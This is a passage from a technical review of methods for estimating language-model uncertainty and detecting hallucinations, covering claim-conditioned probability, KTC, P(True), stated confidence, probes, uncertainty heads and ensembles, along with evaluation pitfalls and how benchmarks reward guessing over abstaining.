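*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) reports other weaknesses of CCP. When CCP flagged only the most suspicious claims, catching up to 20% of the errors, an average of 69% of its flags were correct. CCP is also less accurate in other languages because it relies on an entailment model trained on English. Fadeeva and colleagues measured only an 8% increase in running time, but Dentan and colleagues report that running entailment models can take longer than generating the answer.

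Their alternative, KTC, replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. It treats two tokens as contradictory if they usually appear next to the same words. For example, "699" and "499" can both complete a price, so they have similar neighbours. KTC builds a graph in which a link between two tokens is stronger the less they contradict each other. With $L$ as the graph's Laplacian (here in its unnormalised form) and $\Pi$ as a diagonal matrix of the tokens' probabilities, it computes:

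$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2} e^{-\tau L}\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\text{Tr}\!\left(\Pi^{1/2} e^{-\tau L}\, \Pi^{1/2}\right)}, \qquad \text{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, and $\tau$ controls how much weight the links get. Two equally likely tokens that fully contradict each other give 0.69 nats, the ordinary entropy of two equal options. If they don't contradict each other at all, the score approaches zero as $\tau$ grows. In tests on 16 models and four European languages, CCP performed slightly better than KTC on average, but KTC was at least 8.2 times as fast without a graphics processor, and 78% of KTC's most confident flags were correct.

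Both methods miss confident hallucinations, because they depend on the model giving some probability to an alternative.

### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a way to have a model evaluate its own answers. After the model answers a question, a second prompt contains the question, the proposed answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is true. The uncertainty is one minus the probability of the token "True", so a probability of 0.7 gives an uncertainty of 0.3. This requires running the model a second time, but only to generate one token.

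The name P(True) covers procedures that need very different amounts of computation. Fadeeva and colleagues simply asked whether each claim was true and got AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.61 on the four models. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a fuller version, in which the prompt contains worked examples of questions, varied sampled answers and whether the main answer was correct. The examples teach the model that disagreement among samples suggests an error, but this version requires the repeated sampling that a single-answer method is supposed to avoid. A high score for P(True) in a published comparison may therefore not apply to the simpler version.

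Some interfaces return no probabilities, so Bouchard and Chauhan had models judge answers as "incorrect", "I am not sure" or "correct", and scored these verdicts 0, 0.5 and 1. On simple arithmetic problems answered by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best such judge had an AUROC of 0.51, almost the same as guessing, while normalised semantic entropy reached 0.88. They note that newer models may judge better. A model that judges its own answer may also repeat its original mistake, since it draws on the same knowledge both times.

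### Stated confidence

A model can also report its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer. This requires only the model's text output, so researchers can test it on any commercial model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites Xiong and colleagues (2024) as evidence that language models are overconfident. Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 show that some still are, but the degree of overconfidence varies widely.

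*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average stated confidence of about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

| GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence, buried evidence | Answers | Share right |
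|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 118 | 81.4% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 0% |

These figures imply 26 wrong answers, 22 of them with a stated confidence of at least 90. Flagging every answer below 90 would catch only four errors, and rescaling the confidences would not help.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had lower (better) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than Google's previous generation. More reasoning also seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high.

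By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on prediction-market questions and found the worst calibration in one with extended reasoning, GPT-5.2-XHigh. Its ECE was 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, even though it wrote 26 times as many tokens. Other differences between the two models could explain the gap, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning than testing one model at several settings. The result may also depend on the type of question, since predicting a future event differs from recalling a fact. Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than one would get by always predicting the overall frequency of "yes", and only slightly.

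Average calibration error can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12. But in their worst confidence bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 0.50 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1.

### Semantic entropy probes

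As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Kossen and colleagues tested whether a hidden state contains enough information to predict semantic entropy without sampling more answers. They trained a probe for each model as follows:

1. The model writes its most probable answer to a training question, and the software saves a hidden state.
2. The model writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the software computes their semantic entropy.
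3. The software divides the training questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

For example, if four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.6. For a new question, the probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability:

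$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Running the probe adds almost no computation to generating the answer. Its training data need no labels for right and wrong answers, because the target comes from the model's own samples. The probe also works, slightly less well, on the hidden state at the end of the question, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

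Kossen and colleagues tested probes on open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, biomedical questions, real Google searches and questions about Wikipedia passages. The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values came from biomedical questions, many of which have yes-or-no answers. These answers usually have low entropy, so the probe could score well just by recognising the question type.

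Another experiment tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty about the answer. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 26% to 78% and lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though its training data included no questions with passages.

Researchers can also train a probe, called an accuracy probe, to predict directly whether an answer is correct. When the training and test questions came from the same set, accuracy probes detected errors about as well as semantic entropy probes. On question sets left out of training, semantic entropy probes had AUROCs 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model is good at, which doesn't help with new subjects.

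The semantic entropy probes detected errors less well than semantic entropy itself. Like semantic entropy, they also miss wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Kossen and colleagues tested transfer to new question sets, but not to new languages.

### Uncertainty heads

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger detector, called an uncertainty head, that scores each claim in a long answer. The head is a neural network with about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the main model. For each token, it receives the probabilities of the most likely candidates and the model's attention weights, which measure how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. Using attention to only the previous two to five tokens worked best. The head marks the tokens that belong to a claim, combines information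 from the whole answer and outputs the probability that the claim is false. The main model stays frozen, so its answers don't change.

The training data came from the model's answers to 3,300 requests for biographies of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. This cost about $100 per model. Shelmanov and colleagues then tested the head for Mistral 7B on biographies and seven new topics. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for several of these topics. Random guessing would give a score equal to the share of claims that are false.

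| Topic | Random | CCP | Best other trained detector | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The head beat CCP on every topic, and another trained detector beat the head only on landmarks. Adding other topics to the training data improved the results by at most 0.02. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, so part of the head's advantage over CCP, which was not trained on those labels, could come from learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

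Shelmanov and colleagues also trained a head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and tested it on biographies in three other languages. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), a news article from the university where several of the researchers work, reports improvements over "other systems" of 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. These are percentage-point gains over the best method that needs no training. Lookback Lens, a simpler trained detector that uses attention, also transferred well. The head beat it by 5 points in German and 6 in Chinese, and tied with it in Russian. All of these tests used biographies, so they don't show whether a head can handle a new language and a new topic together.

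On validation biographies, a head using attention and token probabilities scored 64.2 out of 100, while one using hidden states instead scored 58.2. Adding hidden states to the other two inputs lowered the score to 58.9. Shelmanov told MBZUAI that detectors based on hidden states tend to memorise which topics they handle well.

This result complicates a theoretical argument by Liang and colleagues. A model combines the outputs of its components into hidden states, converts these into token probabilities, and uses those to produce answers with particular meanings. Each stage can lose information, so they argue that an earlier stage contains at least as much information about uncertainty as a later one. Their example is a mathematics question to which a model with only 0.5 billion parameters repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state was near a direction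 associated with uncertainty. One example does not show how often this happens. The validation results also show that a detector trained on limited data can do worse when it receives more information.

Uncertainty heads added 5% to the running time, not counting the separate step of splitting the answer into claims. They may be inconvenient in practice because they need attention weights, which some fast implementations of language models don't make available. Dentan and colleagues left another attention-based detector out of their comparison for this reason. Shelmanov and colleagues warn that uncertainty heads cannot help when training has made a model confident in false information.

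### Combining several scores

Bouchard and Chauhan's software package, UQLM, combines scores by taking a weighted average of $K$ confidence scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \hat{s}_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Suppose an answer has a length-normalised probability of 0.74 and the model rates it "I am not sure", which counts as 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined confidence is 0.64. To choose the weights, a developer needs answers already marked right or wrong. The software can search for the weights that give the highest AUROC and then pick a threshold, or choose the weights and threshold together.

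Bouchard and Chauhan tested the package on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. They compared methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with right answers as the class to detect. They conclude that the ensemble typically beats its components, but for Gemini 1.0 Pro it beat the best single score on only one set, which contained mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). It tied on two sets and did slightly worse on three. The best single score changed from set to set, so the ensemble's main benefit is protection against choosing a bad one. A developer could also use the same labelled answers to choose a single score.

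Several components of this ensemble compared the answer with 15 more samples, so it was not a single-answer method. A developer can leave those components out and combine only token probabilities and the model's verdict.

### What each method requires

All of these scores need some labelled answers to set a threshold, but they differ in what else they need. Stated confidence works through any interface that returns text, and *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* collected it in 2026 from six laboratories' models. Scores based on token probabilities need an interface that returns those probabilities, and Bouchard and Chauhan noted in 2025 that many don't. They could get the probabilities from Gemini 1.0 Pro but not from their version of GPT-3.5. Probes and uncertainty heads need internal states, so outside developers can use them only with open models they run themselves.

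| Method | Needs from the model | Training labels | Extra cost per answer | Use through a commercial interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None | Almost none | Only if it returns probabilities |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities of several alternatives per token | None | About 8% in early tests, sometimes over 100%, plus splitting into claims | Only if it returns enough alternatives |
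| P(True), simple version | Probability of "True" | None | A second run of the model | Only if it returns probabilities; otherwise a verdict in words |
| Stated confidence | Text | None | A few tokens | Yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None, but ten samples per training question | Almost none | No |
| Uncertainty head | Attention weights and token probabilities | Claims labelled true or false | About 5%, plus splitting into claims | No |
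| UQLM ensemble | Text, plus probabilities if available | Answers marked right or wrong | Up to 15 more answers and a verdict | Yes, with the text-based scores |

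## When uncertainty scores miss hallucinations

The detection methods described so far all rest on the assumption that a model's uncertainty is higher when it hallucinates. Most of their tests used short questions with one correct answer. To check whether the assumption holds more widely, Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 uncertainty estimators, including semantic entropy, claim-conditioned probability, P(True) and the graph scores, on four tasks. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

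### Forty-six scores on four tasks

One of the tasks, RAGTruth, tests intrinsic hallucination. Models summarise documents, answer questions about passages or turn data into prose, and human annotators mark every part of a response that contradicts the supplied text or lacks support in it. A response with any marked part counts as hallucinated. The other three tasks come from *HalluLens* and test extrinsic hallucination. PreciseWikiQA contains short factual questions, and LongWiki contains questions that call for long answers. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented things, and any response that accepts the false premise counts as an error. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, graded the responses on these three tasks.

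RAGTruth's human labels limited which models Agnimo and colleagues could use. The labels apply only to the responses that six models wrote when researchers built the dataset, so they fed those responses back through the models that wrote them to recover the token probabilities. This works only with open models, so they used the three small open ones, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and used the same three for the other tasks. All three date from 2023, and the figures may not hold for today's much larger models.

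The table gives AUROCs for some of the scores, averaged over the three models. The attention score sums contributions from the model's attention weights over the response's tokens.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
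| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Graph degree (entailment) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The scores did best on short factual questions, the kind many of them were designed for. Several reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, even though the questions were so hard that 86% to 93% of the models' marked answers were wrong. Semantic entropy's AUROC there was 0.74 for Mistral but 0.59 for Llama 2 13B.

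On RAGTruth, semantic entropy's average score for detecting hallucinations was 0.42, and its score for Mistral was 0.32. Hallucinated responses therefore tended to have lower entropy than supported ones. A developer who chose semantic entropy for its good results on Mistral's short answers and then used it on document summaries would mostly flag supported responses. The scores may be low partly because semantic entropy measures disagreement among newly sampled responses, without using the recorded response that the annotators marked.

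Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well rankings of uncertainty estimators carry over between tasks and between models. Tau is the share of estimator pairs ranked in the same order in both settings minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With the model fixed, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, which means the better of two estimators on one task was also better on another about 55% of the time. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

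The worst-performing estimators were more consistent across tasks and models than the best. One group of estimators fits a statistical distribution to the hidden states of training examples and treats a response as uncertain if its hidden state is far from that distribution. Two of these estimators finished among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the same model writes both true and false responses, so the hidden state of a hallucination need not be unusual.

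Some estimators also gave much the same results despite needing different amounts of compute. Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and an estimator that combines sequence probability with repeated sampling ranked the responses similarly, with correlations of at least 0.78. Sequence probability alone is therefore a sensible baseline, and a score that needs more compute should have to beat it on the task at hand.

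RAGTruth is also hard for methods that don't use uncertainty. AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, averaged 0.71 on it, compared with 0.69 for the attention score. On PreciseWikiQA, where it had access to the reference answers, AlignScore reached 0.90. The low scores on RAGTruth are therefore only partly due to the weakness of uncertainty as a signal.

### Response length as a detector

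On RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, counting the tokens in a response gave an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting hallucinations, while the best uncertainty estimator, the attention score, reached 0.69. Of this model's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth contained a hallucination.

Longer responses are more likely to be counted as hallucinated because a single unsupported phrase is enough to count against the whole response. If every sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence response would have a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence response would have a 64% chance. An uncertainty score that rises with length can therefore appear to detect hallucinations even if it doesn't measure doubt about any particular statement.

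Sequence probability depends on response length, because every extra token lowers the product of token probabilities. On RAGTruth, its AUROC for Llama 2 13B was 0.63, but only 0.35 after length normalisation. Agnimo and colleagues also divided each model's responses into five groups of similar length and computed AUROCs within each group. Length alone was then only slightly better than chance, at 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability fell to near or below chance on both Llama models, but stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups on Mistral. Both scores therefore contained information about Mistral's hallucinations beyond response length, but mostly measured length on the Llama models.

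Response length worked even better on questions about invented things. For Llama 2 13B, it had an AUROC of 0.87, as high as the attention score, perhaps because refusals are shorter than invented descriptions. Length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.25 on the same responses. Reversing that score would give 0.75, but a developer would need labelled responses to know to reverse it.

### What a model's own probabilities leave out

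An uncertainty score describes what a model believes, while a hallucination depends on how those beliefs compare with the evidence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* expresses this gap mathematically by comparing the model's probabilities $p_M$ with those of a stronger model, $p_O$, which it calls an oracle. The disagreement about a candidate token $x$ is:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

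Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \parallel p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first term is the square of the average disagreement, and the second measures how much the disagreement varies from one candidate to another.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 3 July and 0.1 to 15 June. If the oracle gives the same probabilities, the squared average disagreement and the variance are both zero. If the oracle reverses them, the average disagreement is 1.76, its square is 3.09 and the variance is 1.74. The model's own entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so we cannot use it to distinguish a well-founded belief from a mistaken one.

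Entropy can still be useful if models tend to be less sure where they are wrong, but researchers have to test this for each kind of error. The oracle in these experiments also makes mistakes, since it is only a larger language model.

### Confident errors about known facts

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer correctly, because a confident wrong answer might otherwise mean only that the model learned something false. They asked each question six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling five more at a temperature of 0.5. They treated the fact as known if all six answers were right.

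Simhi and colleagues then put the questions in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a weak student called Bob only has to pass a hard test, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

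The threshold between certain and uncertain answers was the one that made the fewest mistakes, counting certain wrong answers and uncertain right answers as mistakes. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers made the threshold stricter. Even so, 10% to 40% of the errors were classed as certain. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, plus Gemma 2 27B, whose errors were at least as confident as those of the 9B version.

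Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, seemed to increase the model's confidence in its errors. With the child prompt, about 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the trivia questions that Mistral answered confidently but wrongly under at least one of the two prompts, 28% were answered that way under both. The overlap was 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

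The two prompts are rather artificial, and the follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural ones. It classifies hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. The tests included 56 ordinary prompts, such as requests for help and instructions to answer accurately, which annotators rated as neutral. The table shows how often the same knowledge test produced six right answers, none, or a number in between.

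| Model | Questions | All six right | Mixed | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |

When the prompt changed, the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Between 9% and 43% of the models' wrong answers had high certainty scores, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

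That last range is a share of errors, not of all answers. Under ordinary prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers on about 9% of the Natural Questions facts it knew. Between 20% and 42% of those errors were confident, so confident errors affected roughly 2% to 4% of the known facts. This estimate excludes confident errors about facts the model doesn't know, which neither study was designed to count, so the total could be considerably higher.

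The classification assumes that six right answers show knowledge. To check this, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states to push it towards true answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly fix errors about things the model knows. On trivia, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about facts classified as known and 5% to 7% of the errors about facts classified as unknown. The difference supports the classification, though the corrections in the second group suggest that the model did know some of those facts.

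These results don't contradict Farquhar and colleagues, who never claimed that semantic entropy would catch errors a model makes consistently. But they do show that a model can repeat an error in every sample and still answer correctly when the request is worded differently. Asking the question in several ways should therefore expose some errors that resampling misses, though not those the model repeats under every wording.

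Comparing different models could help for a similar reason. On questions where two models both knew the answer, they usually made different errors. The overlap between their sets of errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. A model's hidden states may also reveal errors that its answers do not. In *HACK*, methods that withheld uncertain answers did well on errors overall but much worse on confident errors, while a probe trained on hidden states did almost as well on confident errors as on errors overall.

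### Misleading prompts and supplied text

In *HACK*, a misleading prompt caused only slightly more errors than a neutral one. On trivia, Gemma got 4.0% of known facts wrong with the neutral prompt, which told it to be truthful, and 4.2% with the misleading prompt about Bob. For Llama on Natural Questions, the figures were 11.9% and 13.9%. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from changing the prompt at all. Some may also be due to having fewer examples, since the knowledge test included three worked examples and the later prompts had only one.

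When a model works from supplied documents, a true statement can still be an intrinsic hallucination. Suppose a model summarises an article about a company and correctly adds the company's founding year, which the article doesn't mention. The model has no reason to be uncertain about the year, so a low uncertainty score is appropriate for the fact but misses the hallucination.

The RAGTruth annotators distinguished such additions from statements that contradict the document. Agnimo and colleagues computed AUROCs separately for each type, and the best estimator detected contradictions better than additions for all three models.

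| Best AUROC on RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the document | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Has no support in the document | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from picking the best of 45 estimators after seeing the results.

Another type of estimator, pointwise mutual information, should in principle detect text that ignores the document. It compares the probability of each token with and without the prompt:

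$$U_{\text{PMI}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr]$$

The score is near zero, indicating uncertainty, if removing the prompt $x$ barely changes the probabilities, and strongly negative if the prompt makes the response much more likely. On RAGTruth, this estimator had an average AUROC of 0.33, so hallucinated responses tended to depend on the prompt more than supported ones did, possibly because a response can take names and numbers from a document and still combine them wrongly.

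### Errors built on earlier errors

A model writing a long answer treats its own earlier text as part of the prompt, so one error can lead to others, which researchers call snowballing. For example, if the model writes that a scientist born in Leeds was born in York, it may then name a school in York. The school fits the first error, so the model gives it a high probability.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* measured snowballing, in which one false claim leads to another, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. In the largest model, the rate was about 29% after a true claim and about 50% after a false one. The pattern remained when the analysis included only responses with both true and false claims, which partly controls for difficult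 topics. However, neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so the model may get both wrong because it knows little about that detail, rather than because the first error caused the second.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that one error causes the next. In the text between a false claim and the following claim, it reduced the probability of tokens on which the model and the oracle disagreed by an unusual amount, while keeping their average disagreement fixed. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. However, the oracle is a larger model that has to run alongside the first, and some of the improvement could come from its knowledge.

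At the first error, the model's token entropy rose sharply, then fell by half within a single token. Semantic entropy was also lower for the false claims that directly followed:

| Qwen3 model | Entropy at first false claim | Entropy at following false claims | First false claims | Following false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
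| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Across the four models, the following claims had 28% to 34% less semantic entropy, and there were nearly four times as many of them. This comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show that detectors based on the model's own outputs cannot detect these errors, as the paper claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and it could still do so if true claims had even lower entropy.

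Some of the drop may come from the paper's version of semantic entropy, which sorts new responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If the new responses give the right birthplace, none of them will mention a school in York, so they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero. A simpler score, the share of new responses that support the claim, would also be zero, but that would correctly mark the claim as doubtful.

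The paper's figures show that larger models are less reliable only in relative terms, although its title suggests that they are less reliable overall. On a set of long factual questions, the estimated rate of false claims for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it rose from 63% to about 72%, a relative increase of 14%. Larger models also made fewer false claims after the first one, with the number falling from six in the 0.6B model to about two in the 8B model.

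### Questions with several answers or none

Variation among correct answers can make a good detector look useless. Suppose three wrong answers to questions about birthdays each have an entropy of 1.5 and three right ones each have 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 1. Now add three right answers to open questions, such as naming a desert animal, each with an entropy of 2.0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in only nine of the 18 pairs of wrong and right answers, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Goloburda and colleagues found that vague questions can cause the opposite mistake and make a model look too certain.

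The only correct answer to a question about an invented thing is to reject its premise. Claim-conditioned probability had an average AUROC of 0.73 on NonExistentRefusal, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.47 for graph degree. These figures are less reliable than those for the other tasks because the models rarely rejected the premise. Llama 2 7B did so in only 72 of its 2,000 responses, so its AUROCs depend heavily on those few responses.

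### How a test can mislead

A detector's AUROC also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. In some experiments, they measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital city of France is Paris", one of its seven words matches. Precision is 1/7 and recall is 1, so their harmonic mean is 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong.

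The mistake can make a detector look better than it is. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the seven-word answer has a sequence probability of 0.48, compared with 0.9 for "Paris" alone. The longer answer is mislabelled as wrong and also gets a higher uncertainty score, so the test counts it as a hallucination that the detector caught. Agnimo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that both the labelling method and response length can change which estimator seems best.

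Labelling mistakes can also make detectors look worse than they are. If a model confidently answers "UK" and the reference is "United Kingdom", an exact-match test records a confident hallucination. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found enough cases like this, especially from instruction-tuned models, that they added filters for synonyms and near matches. The filters removed 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations, probably including some real errors, because they were deliberately strict. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 apparent hallucinations by hand and found only one that was essentially correct.

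Long answers need a rule for turning many claims into one label. LongWiki combines the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims relative to a target of 32. A response with ten true claims and no false ones scores only 0.476, so the main analysis counts it as an error because it falls below 0.5. Llama 2 13B often wrote few claims, and the combined score labelled 1,729 of its 1,999 responses as errors, compared with 1,262 when the only requirement was that at least half the claims were true. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increased semantic entropy's AUROC for this model from 0.58 to 0.68, but left only 26 responses that were not errors.

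Many experiments use a language model as the judge, and the judge can be wrong. Agnimo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Qwen2.5 72B to see how much this mattered. The estimators stayed in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.995. But on Mistral's LongWiki responses, the two judges gave the same label only 72% of the time. The ranking of estimators is therefore more trustworthy than the labels on individual responses, although comparing two judges cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

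## Withholding, trimming or looking up an uncertain answer

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still build software around it that uses an uncertainty score to withhold an answer, delete its doubtful claims or search for evidence. Agnimo and colleagues list abstention, extra verification and retrieval among the common uses of these scores. Each use needs a rule for how high the uncertainty must be before the software acts.

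### When answering is worth the risk

The right amount of caution depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is:

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when the confidence $c$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with confidence 0.6 then has an expected score of −0.6 and should be withheld, while one with confidence 0.8 has an expected score of +0.2. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9 points.

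Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed stating this threshold and penalty in the instructions of existing tests. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which seems to be a slip, since their formula gives 3.

The rule works only if $c$ is the real chance of being right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 81% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 or more. With a penalty of 3, those answers would still earn an average of 0.26 points each. With a penalty of 9, they would lose an average of 0.86 points each, even though the model's stated confidence would be high enough for the software to give them.

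### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize mistakes, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and any guess is better than abstaining. A model that guesses a birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

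They argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist despite training meant to remove them. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by their test scores, so they favour models that guess. Adding a few special tests for hallucination would do little to change this, because the other tests would still reward guessing.

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with two of the company's models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows show the same answers under different penalties.

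| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, answers more questions correctly but makes nearly three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below 0, which is the score of a model that never answered.

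SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers with few wrong ones. The test was not designed to reward guessing, but reporting only accuracy creates an incentive to guess.

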